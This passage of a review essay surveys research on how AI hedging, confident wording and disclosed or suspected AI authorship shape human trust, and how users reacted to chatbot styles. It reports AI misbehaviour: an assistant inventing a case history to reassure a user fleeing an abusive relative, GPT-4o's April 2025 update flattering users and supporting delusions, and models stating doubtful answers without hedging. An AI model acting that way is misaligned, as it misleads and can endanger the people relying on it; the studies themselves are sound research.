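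The experiment also tested an unusually poor estimate. Across all 554 placements analysed, the model's stated belief ranked a correct placement above a wrong one 65% of the time. On the harder set that supplied the raters' examples, it did no better than chance. A better estimate would produce better hedges, but even a stronger model may be too confident when pieces look alike. When the researchers added look-alike pieces, all three models they tested made many more mistakes without becoming much less certain. The piece that a model rated most likely changed in 38 to 46% of cases, usually to a look-alike, and the model was almost as confident in its new choice. A rule that hedges only uncertain answers would miss many of these errors.

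By default, the models rarely hedged. GPT-5.5 asked for clarification after 6% of instructions, and generic hedges made up less than 1% for every model. Raters seemed to prefer the original messages, even though these hid errors best. Those who saw them rated the interaction 4.08 out of 5 for smoothness, compared with 3.29 for those who saw hedges in the right places and 3.00 for those who saw the board. Training an assistant on these ratings would reward it for the original messages, consistent with the bias against uncertainty in preference data.

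### Confident wording and missed errors

Confident wording can also mislead readers who have everything they need to find a mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture with a short moral scenario, followed by a model's judgement and explanation. Some explanations were sound, while others left out an important step, contradicted themselves or invented a detail. The researchers also varied the wording, using terms such as "might" and "possibly" in the hedged version and "definitely" and "without doubt" in the confident one.

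| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement with the judgement (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

People reported fewer errors when the wording was confident, and the effect was statistically significant. Park and colleagues interpret this as weaker scrutiny. But the figures appear to include sound explanations, where a reported error is a false alarm. On the flawed explanations alone, people reported errors about 58% of the time on average, higher than the figure for any of the three wordings. Some of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. Still, the effect was strongest for explanations with a missing step, where people did overlook more of the flaws. Those flaws are the hardest to see because the explanation states nothing false.

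Neither agreement nor trust changed significantly with the wording. Confident wording could still do harm, because this experiment could hardly have detected a change in trust. Among people who read a flawed explanation, those who reported an error rated their trust in the system at 1.99 on average, and those who missed it rated it at 3.12. If confident wording made an extra 6.5% of readers (about one in 15) miss the error, average trust would rise by only 0.065 × (3.12 − 1.99) ≈ 0.07 points, too little for a trust questionnaire to detect.

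Explicit assurance may add little to a plain statement. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that people relied on plain answers such as "The answer is…" even more than on emphatic ones such as "I am 100% sure it is…". If an assistant states a doubtful claim as plainly as a well-supported one, readers will probably take it as certain.

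### The same hedge in another language

Readers might learn to ignore hedging where it is a common courtesy. Japanese speakers routinely use weak expressions such as "I think", while German and Mandarin speakers tend to use stronger ones. Rathi and colleagues found that models follow these customs. GPT-4o, when prompted to express its confidence, used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers, but moderate or strong ones in 91 to 96% of its French and English answers.

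The test of how people respond involved three groups of 45 bilingual people, who knew English and either French, German or Japanese. Each person saw difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, with only the beginning of the model's answer ("I think it's…"). From this wording alone, they chose whether to rely on the model or look the answer up.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
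|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on the model when it sounded certain | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o was wrong when it sounded certain | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers when it sounded certain | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row multiplies the first two. It is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different questions, and it doesn't account for how often the model sounds certain in each language. But it shows that people can face a higher risk in a language where the model hedges more.

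The same people were also more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. This fits the idea that people take hedges less seriously where speakers use them as a matter of style. But they also relied more on confident and moderate answers in Japanese, so they may simply have trusted the model more in that language.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, studied how people interpret expressions of confidence. In each of seven languages, seven to ten native speakers read 80 answers worded with different levels of confidence. For each answer, they gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to it. The average range was 22 to 29 percentage points wide, depending on the language, so even a perfectly chosen hedge gives readers only a rough idea of how likely an answer is to be right.

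Readers' interpretations also varied by language. Italian and Hindi speakers read the most doubtful expressions as more confident than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read the most confident ones as less confident. Some of this difference may come from the expressions themselves, because a model wrote a separate set for each language. The Japanese result can be consistent with the high reliance that Rathi and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things, and a person can think an assistant sounds unsure but still rely on its answer.

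Information about a model's confidence also gets lost before it reaches the reader. Terranova and colleagues compared internal confidence with stated confidence in 23 versions of small and medium-sized open models. On multiple-choice questions, the models' internal probabilities matched their accuracy best, followed by verbal hedges and then stated percentages. On open questions, which are closer to what people ask an assistant, verbal hedges did slightly better than internal probabilities, but both were off by about 50 percentage points on average. Larger models were better calibrated, so the strongest assistants may do considerably better.

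The effect of a hedge on trust depends on four separate steps: how well the model can estimate its chance of being right, which words it uses for that estimate, what readers take those words to mean, and what they decide to do. Steyvers and colleagues found that much of the information about the model's confidence is lost between its estimate and readers' interpretation of its words, and even a reader who interprets every word correctly can't recover an estimate that the answer never expressed.

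### Less competent but more honest

So far, hedging has mostly lowered trust, whether or not the drop was warranted, but some people in a small Danish experiment reacted the opposite way. In *Framing the Machine* (2025), a master's thesis at Aalborg University, Jacobsen, Hansen and Argot had 24 people answer 20 yes-or-no questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot sounded either certain or uncertain, and called itself either "I" or "the system".

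The students measured several kinds of trust separately, on scales from 1 to 5. People rated the chatbot's competence at 3.40 when it sounded certain, regardless of how it referred to itself, and at 2.75 when it hedged as "I". Its integrity score was highest when it hedged as "I", at 3.52, compared with 3.03 when it hedged as a "system". That difference was significant, but the difference from the confident versions was not. The experiment therefore shows that people found the chatbot more honest when it hedged as "I" than as a "system", but it is only weak evidence that they found hedging as "I" more honest than sounding certain.

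Participants' reactions in the interviews show how one style could have both effects. One participant said, "It felt honest when it said 'I'm not sure'", according to *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025), the university's account of the thesis. Another said, "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately." Others dismissed the chatbot as soon as it wrote "I think", and a few said that early hedging made them doubt its later answers. The experiment had 24 participants, mostly acquaintances of the students, so it can't establish how common each reaction is.

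These reactions are compatible because one concerns the speaker's knowledge and the other the speaker's honesty. A speaker who hedges admits ignorance, which gives readers a reason to think the speaker knows less but also suggests that the speaker isn't trying to impress them. A reader can conclude that the chatbot is honest but that its answer isn't worth much, and then look elsewhere. In the Aalborg experiment, people were more likely to name Google as their main source when the chatbot hedged as "I" than when it sounded certain as "the system".

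Hedging probably lowers trust most when a reader wants a quick fact and has another source at hand. Some of the Aalborg participants wanted only a yes or no on subjects that didn't interest them. Hedging is more likely to make an answer seem honest when the question seems hard enough to justify doubt, or when the alternative is a confident answer without evidence. One participant trusted the chatbot more after it admitted uncertainty, taking this as a sign that the subject was complex.

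However, the students had instructed the chatbot to sound uncertain in half of the conditions and had made its answers wrong at random. Its hedges therefore gave no information about which answers to doubt, and the people who thought it was being candid were responding to its tone.

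## Experiments on AI-written messages between people

Many claims that AI polish destroys trust rest on experiments about emails, profiles and posts that people write for each other. In most of these experiments, the researchers told readers that AI had helped, so a fall in trust may be a reaction to that disclosure rather than to the wording. To isolate the effect of AI style, an experimenter has to compare human text with AI text while readers believe that a person wrote both.

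### When readers know that AI helped

Disclosing that AI wrote a message can greatly lower people's opinion of the sender. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or an application for a job as a nanny. ChatGPT had written every email. They told some participants that Alex had generated the text with a chatbot and changed nothing, and others that Alex had written it alone. Those told about the chatbot rated Alex 1.69 standard deviations lower across ten traits, including sincerity and trustworthiness. Both groups read the same emails, so the wording can't explain the difference.

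The penalty seems to come from what people expect of a personal message. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, describes a second experiment by Zhu and Molnar, with 654 people and a wider range of messages, including an apology for a cancelled dinner. Readers who knew the sender had used AI thought that the sender had made less effort and that the message reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. These beliefs statistically accounted for the whole penalty, although the researchers measured them rather than varying them.

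How much disclosing AI use hurts readers' opinion of an author depends on what the text is for. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, had 261 people in Japan read several texts and rate each text's author. They then told participants that AI had generated or edited between 0 and 100% of the text, highlighted those sentences and asked for the ratings again. In fact, GPT-4o had written all the texts, and software had chosen the highlighted sentences at random. Across 990 evaluations, participants lowered their ratings of the author more when the stated percentage was higher. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring and likability fell most for social writing, such as a letter to a friend in hospital. Ratings of competence fell less for these letters than for factual texts such as an encyclopedia entry.

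Participants' explanations suggest that a belief about the author can change how a style sounds. In 132 of 929 comments, they complained of awkward or "mechanical" writing, though they had already read and rated the same words. One thought the AI's sentences contained more technical terms, which could only have been chance. Another, who had heard that a report contained no AI text, called its author "very intelligent, capable, and sincere". Some participants may have noticed real flaws on looking again. Being asked the same questions straight after the disclosure may also have prompted participants to change their answers, so the experiment may exaggerate the penalty. Still, people who say that AI writing sounds cold may partly be reacting to knowing that an AI wrote it.

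Disclosure can also make people less willing to use what a message tells them. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, showed 547 people an email or a social media post in favour of remote work from a man called JT, then told them who had written it. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7:

| Stated author | Trust in JT (post) | Trust in JT (email) | Would use the information (post) | Would use the information (email) |
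|---|---|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.59 | 5.53 | 5.20 | 5.55 |
| JT with AI help | 4.80 | 5.38 | 4.74 | 5.46 |
| AI alone | 4.15 | 4.11 | 4.30 | 4.23 |

AI help made no significant difference to trust in the work email. Trust fell sharply when AI had written the text "without any assistance or oversight by JT", and it is reasonable to trust JT less if he may not have read his own email. Participants thought it important to disclose AI help (5.40 out of 7) but expected disclosure to hardly affect their view of a text (4.17, where 4 is neutral). Sahebi and colleagues call the conflict between wanting disclosure and punishing it a disclosure paradox, because it gives honest senders a reason not to disclose AI help.

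*Managers who use AI to write emails seen as less sincere* (Dolan, 2025) describes the best-known result of this kind. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman asked 1,158 American professionals about a supervisor's email congratulating a team on reaching its goals. Participants knew how much AI had helped. Over 80% considered the supervisor sincere when the AI had made only light edits. When it had written most of the email, about 40% did according to Dolan, or 40 to 52% according to Asianet Newsable. Participants were also less likely to agree that the supervisor was the author, with 93% agreeing when the help was light and 25% when it was heavy and they couldn't see the supervisor's prompt.

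Participants thought less of the manager when the emails were heavily assisted, but they rated those emails as no less effective, and sometimes as slightly more effective. This suggests that the style of the emails wasn't the problem. A congratulatory email is an extreme case, since it contains little besides the sender's goodwill. Several participants said they would mind AI less in factual updates or routine reminders.

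### When readers only suspect

People can trust a message less because they wrongly suspect that an AI wrote it. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Jakesch, French and colleagues, 2019) reports three experiments in which Americans read real Airbnb profiles, all written by the hosts themselves, and rated their trust in each host from 0 to 100. In the first experiment, half of the participants believed that an AI system had generated every profile, and the other half believed that the hosts had written them. Average trust was 66.64 in both groups.

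Trust fell only when people believed they were looking at a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more strongly participants suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. This is a correlation, and someone who disliked a host might have suspected AI for that reason.

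The third experiment comes closer to separating an AI-like style from the suspicion it arouses. A separate group had picked out 15 profiles that sounded like AI and 15 that sounded human. The averages here follow from the researchers' regression:

| What participants believed | Trust, AI-like profiles | Trust, human-like profiles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote every profile | 71.1 | 69.3 | +1.8 |
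| AI wrote some, with no labels | 70.3 | 71.5 | −1.3 |
| AI wrote some, with labels on the AI-like profiles | 68.7 | 71.3 | −2.5 |
| AI wrote some, and participants first judged who wrote each one | 66.2 | 69.4 | −3.2 |

An AI-like style did not lower trust in the hosts when participants believed that people had written all the profiles. It made a difference only when participants had a reason to wonder who the author was. Even then, trust in the AI-like profiles fell by less than one point when the profiles had no labels, and much of the change in the gap between the two styles came from slightly higher trust in the human-like profiles. Trust in the AI-like profiles fell by about five points when participants had to judge authorship before rating trust. Asking readers whether a text sounds like AI can therefore create part of the distrust that an experiment measures.

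Real and suspected AI use can have opposite effects. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, ran two randomised experiments on smart replies, the short answers that a messaging app suggests. According to *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, people with access to smart replies wrote faster and, under certain conditions, seemed more cooperative to their partners. But people sometimes thought worse of a partner they suspected of using the tool. The tone of messages improved even when the researchers left out the text that AI had suggested, so the suggestions may also have changed how people wrote their own messages.

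### What people look for, and how seldom they look

Readers who do suspect AI often suspect the wrong texts. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read profiles for job, dating and accommodation sites and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time. Money for correct answers made no real difference, and neither did immediate feedback. Participants agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so they must have shared some of the same wrong ideas:

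| Feature of the profile | What participants took it as a sign of | Who was more likely to have written it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or repetitive content | AI | AI |
| Grammatical mistakes | AI | A person |
| Long words or unusual word pairs | AI | A person |
| First-person wording or family topics | A person | No reliable difference |

A rule that counted only nonsense and repetition would have been right 58.8% of the time. The researchers also trained software to predict participants' guesses and used it to select AI-written profiles likely to seem human. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

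These figures may not apply to today's assistants. The researchers customised GPT-3-era models to write profiles, so the texts probably had little of the house style that regular users now recognise. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, nearly everyone who chatted with the model could tell it was an AI, though not only from its wording.

Recognising a style matters only if readers think about who wrote the text, and they seldom do so unprompted. In Zhu and Molnar's first experiment, one group was told nothing about how Alex had written the email, and another was told that it could be entirely human-written or entirely AI-written. On a scale where 0 is the average rating, Alex scored 0.39 when readers knew the email was human-written and −0.94 when they knew Alex had used AI. The group told nothing gave Alex 0.43, and the group told it could be either gave 0.13.

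Suppose that uncertain readers average the two confirmed ratings, giving each a weight that matches how likely they think it is. Their rating then reveals how strongly they suspected AI:

**implied chance of AI = (0.39 − 0.13) ÷ (0.39 + 0.94) ≈ 20%**

Zhu and Molnar consider this too trusting, because 46% of participants had themselves used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But someone who uses AI once in two weeks may write most messages without it, and many users only tidy up their own drafts. One in five might be close to the true rate for messages that AI wrote in full. More surprisingly, readers who were told nothing rated Alex as if there were no chance of AI use. The second experiment, seven months later, had the same result. Dolan reports that frequent AI users were no more suspicious than other people.

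### AI style when readers don't know

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested how AI writing affects readers who don't know AI was involved. They asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political proposals each, drawn from a pool of 100. For each proposal, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the bullet points or the writer's paragraph. The writers could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, then chose which version they would use to explain their view to someone. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version in 63% of cases.

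A separate group of 10,017 readers, who were not told about AI, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 qualities. The comparison is between each writer's own version and the AI version, excluding cases where the writer preferred their own. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions. Readers found the AI text 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative. They also thought its writers had more education and higher incomes. All three models shifted impressions by about the same amount, and almost always in the same direction.

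The AI versions also made writers harder to tell apart. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unusually unsure gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who already seemed very sure gained 2.6. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, since a paragraph can get an unusually low score by chance. But readers' impressions matched the writers' descriptions of themselves less well when AI had helped. Readers therefore learn less from the AI version about how sure a writer is.

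Some of this effect comes from content rather than style, because a model given only a rating has to supply the arguments itself. Across the 20 qualities rated on a 100-point scale, AI changed impressions by an average of 10.5 points when it had only the writer's rating, 10.2 when it had the bullet points, and 4.8 when it had the full paragraph and was told to rewrite it. The last figure is the closest to an effect of wording alone, though a rewrite can change the content too.

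To find out whether these impressions affected trust, Röttger and colleagues had 802 new readers play a trust game with real money. In each round, a reader received 20p, read a paragraph by "another study participant", and decided how much of the money to send to the writer. The researchers told readers that the writer would receive three times that amount and could return any part of it. A reader who sent 10p would finish with 25p if the writer returned half of the 30p, or with 10p if the writer kept it all. In fact, the writers made no decisions, and the researchers paid every reader one and a half times what they had sent. Readers didn't know that, so the amount they sent still measured their trust.

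The researchers used 400 pairs of paragraphs in which the AI had worked from bullet points. The AI version had greatly changed readers' impressions of the writer in half of the pairs, and had changed them very little in the other half. To measure persuasion, the researchers showed the same paragraphs to 7,996 other readers and recorded how far each reader's opinion moved towards the paragraph's position on a 100-point scale.

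| Pairs of paragraphs | Extra money sent to the author of the AI version, out of 20p | Extra persuasion from the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| All | +1.56p | +1.41 points |
| Small change in impressions | +0.58p | No significant difference |
| Large change in impressions | +2.49p | +2.87 points |

These readers trusted writers more when the writing came from AI. Both versions in each pair came from the same writer, who was no more likely to return the money after using AI, so the writer's character didn't justify the extra trust. However, readers might have trusted the human version too little rather than the AI version too much. The game also measured whether readers trusted a person with 12p, which they could do without believing every claim in the paragraph.

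The comparison between large and small changes is harder to interpret, because the researchers selected the pairs and could not assign distortion at random. AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the pairs with a large change probably included more clumsy human paragraphs. Readers may have sent less money to the people who wrote them. The result doesn't show that adding more polish to a given paragraph would keep raising trust.

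### Reducing the distortion costs popularity

The writers welcomed the idea of AI making their writing clearer, rating it 80.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, but objected to it making their political views seem more extreme, which they rated 35.0. Yet warnings that AI tends to do both had no reliable effect on how often another 669 writers edited or preferred the AI version.

Röttger and colleagues then tried to stop the models from exaggerating people's views. Adding an instruction to preserve the writer's position reduced the exaggeration only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Reranking worked better. In this method, the model writes several drafts and software picks the one that best meets a chosen goal. The researchers trained one reward model to predict how readers would perceive the position in an AI draft. A second used the writer's bullet points to predict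 how readers would perceive the writer's own paragraph. For each AI draft, the software then calculated:

**extra extremity = (draft's distance from 50) − (writer's distance from 50)**

A score of 50 is neutral. More writers objected to seeming too extreme than too moderate, so the software multiplied the size of the difference by 0.688 if the draft was too extreme and by 0.448 if it was too moderate. It then chose the draft with the lowest result.

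Suppose the writer's own paragraph would score 70, which is 20 points from neutral. A draft at 85 is 15 points too extreme and gets a penalty of 15 × 0.688 = 10.3. A draft at 60 is 10 points too moderate and gets a penalty of 10 × 0.448 = 4.5. A draft at 74 gets a penalty of only 4 × 0.688 = 2.8, so the software would choose it.

In a test with 769 writers, reranking cut the exaggeration by 54.6%, from 7.4 to 3.4 points. But writers preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The boosts to perceived confidence and clarity, which writers liked, also shrank by 27.3% and 26.9%. Readers who found a writer extreme also tended to find that writer confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clear (0.52), so selecting for moderation tended to reduce both.

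A company that trains its models on users' preferences would therefore tend to undo this correction, just as models learn to leave out hedges because raters dislike doubt. The software evaluated drafts only by their position. A version that also required drafts to be clear might lose fewer users, but Röttger and colleagues didn't test one.

### LinkedIn posts with no average effect

A smaller experiment found that AI revision neither raised nor lowered trust in LinkedIn posts. For *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) took six real posts from before 2020 and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma3:4b, revise each with four prompts. Each of the 214 participants rated one original and three AI versions of other posts, all unlabelled. The researchers asked which posts a person had written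 without AI only after participants had rated them.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the AI versions scored 0.016 points higher for trustworthiness, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.093 to 0.125, so any average penalty is probably smaller than a tenth of a point. Ratings of transparency hardly differed either.

Joos and colleagues explain this by readers' failure to notice the AI. Participants judged 49.1% of the posts correctly, which sounds like guessing, but that figure counts "don't know" as a wrong answer. Three-quarters of the posts were also AI versions, so someone who always answered "AI" would have scored 75%. It is more informative to look at each kind of post separately, leaving out the "don't know" answers:

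| Who wrote the post | Participants who said AI | Participants who said human |
|---|---|---|
| AI revised it | 276 (50%) | 275 (50%) |
| A person alone | 48 (25%) | 144 (75%) |

Participants were twice as likely to suspect AI use in the AI versions as in the originals, so they weren't just guessing. They missed half of the AI versions, but that can't fully explain the lack of a penalty.

Comparing the two models also suggests that a recognisable AI style doesn't reduce trust by itself. Participants identified 48.9% of Claude's posts as AI and 37.2% of Gemma's, yet they rated Claude's posts 0.18 points higher for trustworthiness. But Claude may also have written better posts, which could have hidden a penalty for sounding like AI.

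The choice of prompt had a similar effect. Posts from a prompt that asked the model to add a new idea were the easiest to identify as AI-written, but participants trusted them 0.23 points more than posts from a plain request to "refine" the text. Readers had no way to know that the model had invented the idea. Asking the model not to sound like AI didn't make its posts harder to identify. Participants identified 44.6% of them, compared with 38.7% after the plain request.

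Some readers may still penalise the style. In a final questionnaire, 64% of participants agreed that they had judged posts partly by whether they sounded like AI. Those who agreed more strongly tended to trust the AI versions less than the originals (a correlation of −0.18). The researchers didn't vary suspicion, and participants answered this question after a task about spotting AI, which may have affected how they remembered their earlier ratings. The weak correlation is compatible with suspicious readers trusting the AI versions less and the others trusting them slightly more, which would cancel out in the average.

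The LinkedIn and trust game results conflict less than they seem to. Professionals had written and published the LinkedIn posts, so AI had less to improve than in paragraphs that people wrote for an experiment. The models also revised complete posts, while the paragraphs in the trust game came from bullet points. Where AI changed readers' impressions only slightly, Röttger and colleagues found a bonus of 0.58p. A study using a rating scale and a sample of 214 people could easily miss an effect that small.

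### What carries over to assistants

The main reasons for the disclosure penalty mostly disappear when someone asks an assistant a question, because they know a machine will answer. Zhu and Molnar's readers resented a sender who had saved effort and whose feelings might not match the message, but someone asking an assistant a factual question doesn't expect it to spend long on the reply. Setionago (2026) reports in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* that people judge secret AI use more harshly than open use when they compare the two directly, but an assistant's authorship is no secret.

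In these experiments, the participants most like users of an AI assistant were those who believed AI had generated every Airbnb profile. They trusted the hosts as much as the other groups did. When every text comes from the same kind of author, readers can't use the source to choose between texts. The comparison is imperfect because those participants were judging the person described in the profile, and because someone who uses an assistant can also compare its answers with pages that people wrote.

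Doubts about accuracy do carry over to assistants' answers. In the experiment by Nakano and colleagues, complaints about credibility and expertise appeared in 39 comments on factual texts but only 7 on social ones. One participant found a text hard to trust because nobody could tell whether the author had checked the AI's information, and usually nobody has checked an assistant's answer. Yet in Rae (2024), *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions*, people who believed AI had helped with news, travel advice, health information or jokes thought less of the creator but judged the content no differently. The lower willingness to use JT's information may be a special case, because his message was an opinion about remote work and it mattered whether he held it. Doubt about AI in general applies equally to an assistant's plain and polished answers, so changing the style won't remove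 it.

The style could still count against an assistant that writes as if it had feelings. A reader who finds an AI-written apology hollow may think the same of an assistant that is "so sorry to hear that" or delighted by every question, because knowing that the author is a machine makes the feeling less believable. None of these experiments tested that. In studies of declared chatbots, people trusted a voice assistant's empathic remarks but may have found a bot less sincere when it combined praise with agreement.

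The bonus seems more likely than the penalty to carry over, because it comes from the text itself. Clear, informative and confident paragraphs persuaded readers who knew nothing about the author. Readers of an assistant could discount those qualities, but the experiments with declared chatbots suggest that many don't. They may also forget where a claim came from. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on pages from six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written. In a surprise test, participants recognised most of the statements, but apart from the few cases where they remembered the exact site, the estimated chance that they remembered an AI source as AI was zero. They hardly remembered the human-written sites either, so they may have ignored the sources altogether. If people treat an assistant's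 answers the same way, they may remember a claim for longer than they remember doubting it.

The disclosure effect also applies when a user passes on what the assistant wrote. A manager who asks for help with a congratulatory email knows the assistant wrote it, but the team may not. If the house style reveals this, the team may think less of the manager, even if the manager fully trusted the assistant.

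## What users report and do outside the laboratory

In everyday life, people choose their own assistant instead of being randomly assigned a plain or polished one. They get used to it, and they complain or leave for several reasons at once. Interviews, reviews and protests can show what bothers people and how they describe it, but seldom how much of their trust depends on style.

### People who confide in chatbots

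*Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support at least once a week. Over two weeks, the participants wrote 92 diary entries about their conversations and shared 75 transcripts. Each participant then gave an interview.

In the transcripts, the assistants all replied in much the same style. They repeated the user's feelings back, called those feelings normal, complimented the user and confidently proposed solutions. Nearly all the participants (22) reported feeling better during or after their conversations. The researchers think the positive wording helped, an inference they drew from comparing the transcripts with the diaries.

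Seventeen participants described learning to shape how the assistant replied, and one said that "the specificity of my instructions makes me trust the AI a bit more". Instructions can make advice fit a person's situation better, but telling an assistant to call someone "mate" does not make its answers better informed. Volpato and colleagues warn that customising an assistant may create a familiarity that people mistake for trust.

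Several participants disliked the assistants' long lists of advice. The assistants' messages averaged 266 words, while the participants' own averaged 38. One participant compared ChatGPT's attempts at informality to "your dad trying to use Gen Z slang". Another felt "unseen" by the replies until they rewrote the instructions. In these remarks, participants complained that the assistant was tiresome or awkward, but did not accuse it of lying.

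Participants' worries about honesty were mainly about assistants agreeing with users. Half of the participants were concerned about flattery, dependence or isolation, and one suspected that an assistant comforts people because its maker would lose customers if it kept opposing them. Plainer wording might not remove this distrust of a company's motives.

One transcript shows how much harm a reassuring manner could do. A participant who had cut off contact with an abusive relative feared that the relative would come looking. The assistant replied that it had seen many people in that situation and none had been found. The assistant had no such case history, so it had made up the reassurance.

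Everyone in the study already used AI for emotional support every week. This excluded people who had tried it once and found the style unbearable, so the study can't show how common that reaction is.

### When checking is hard work

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge chatbot answers when their task is to find mistakes. Three evaluators read four chatbots' answers to 23 questions over three rounds. The questions in the first round were about real events, those in the second were about everyday problems such as delayed buses, and those in the third were about laws, charters and events that mostly did not exist.

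The evaluators tended to reward length and references. They marked down one clear and complete answer as "too brief", and sometimes gave good credibility scores to answers with irrelevant sources or broken links. In the third round, Gemini's answer correctly stated that a supposed UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, but also included speculation about what had changed in it. No evaluator reported this contradiction.

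Oliveira and colleagues conclude that evaluators relied more on these surface cues as the tasks became denser and harder to check. The design can't establish that, because the questions and the rating forms changed in every round. The researchers also had to leave citations out of the first round's analysis because of a mishap in preparing its materials. That omission might explain the greater attention to references in the second round.

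The three evaluators also belonged to the research team, and the longer answers may have contained more useful information. But the evaluators were academics who knew the purpose of the exercise, and they still missed errors. Someone using a phone to ask about a bus refund will probably check less. The paid raters whose choices are used to train assistants may also be tempted to reward answers that look thorough.

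### Book reviewers who suspect AI

Reviews on Amazon have the advantage that no researcher prompted them. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories, from generative AI to gardening. A language model read the 863 reviews with one to three stars and flagged 38 of them (4.4%) for suspecting that AI had written the book. On closer reading, two of the 38 made no such claim. The other 36 gave these main reasons:

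| Main reason for the suspicion | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Prose style, such as em dashes or repetitive structure | 8 |
| None given | 7 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| Poor writing or editing | 4 |
| Visible traces of AI, such as odd pictures | 4 |
| An author who seems not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's earlier work | 1 |

Fewer than a quarter of these reviewers relied mainly on style. Nobody can check who was right, since Amazon depends on publishers to report AI use and did not show those reports to buyers. But at least two reviewers were wrong, because they accused books from 2018 and 2019 of AI use, before ChatGPT existed.

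Suspicion was far more common in reviews of books about generative AI (35%) than in any other category (under 6%). Those books may contain more AI text, but the subject also seems to make readers more likely to suspect it. Among reviewers who complained strongly of shallow content, 13% also blamed AI when the book was about AI, compared with 4.4% when it was about history, gardening or self-help. Some readers may be using "AI-generated" as a new way to say a book is bad.

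The link between suspicion of AI and low ratings is hard to interpret. Of the reviews flagged for suspicion, 68.4% gave one star, compared with 50.1% of the other critical reviews. Suspicion may have lowered the rating, or a disappointing book may have caused both. Dibia also looked for suspicion only in critical reviews, so the figures leave out any reader who suspected AI but still gave the book five stars.

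Books suspected of being AI-written did not sell visibly worse than the others in the sample. Their median bestseller rank was 5.5, compared with 7.0 for the rest, a difference well within chance. One book kept an average of 4.1 stars over 4,603 reviews, although half of its 18 most prominent critical reviews accused it of being AI-written. But the sample included only bestsellers, so it would have missed any book whose sales had collapsed because of suspicion.

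Complaints about online posts have the same limits. Bloomberg Law's *The Em Dash Wars* (2026) describes a marketer who read about 200 LinkedIn posts, judged that roughly three-quarters came from AI, and lost "a little bit of respect" for the people who posted them. Her figure is a guess, and the experiments on human authorship suggest that such guesses are often wrong. PRSA's *Which Signs of AI Writing Disengage People Most?* (2026) lists phrases that readers call out, including "It's important to note that", which is common in corporate writing. According to the analysis it summarises, marketing text that seems AI-written puts people off but doesn't always reduce their engagement.

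### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI noticeably changed ChatGPT's manner twice in 2025, and users objected both times. People who use ChatGPT know that a machine is answering, so hidden authorship can't explain their complaints.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to VentureBeat (2025), users had widely reported that the assistant flattered them, praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and acknowledged that ChatGPT's personality deeply affects how people trust it. A user on the company's forum, in the thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, called the praise "manipulation".

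This is the clearest case of users objecting to a friendly manner as dishonest, but it doesn't isolate style, because the update changed what the assistant told people as well as how it spoke. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the effects. An assistant that calls a terrible business plan brilliant, for example, would still be giving bad advice if its tone were drier.

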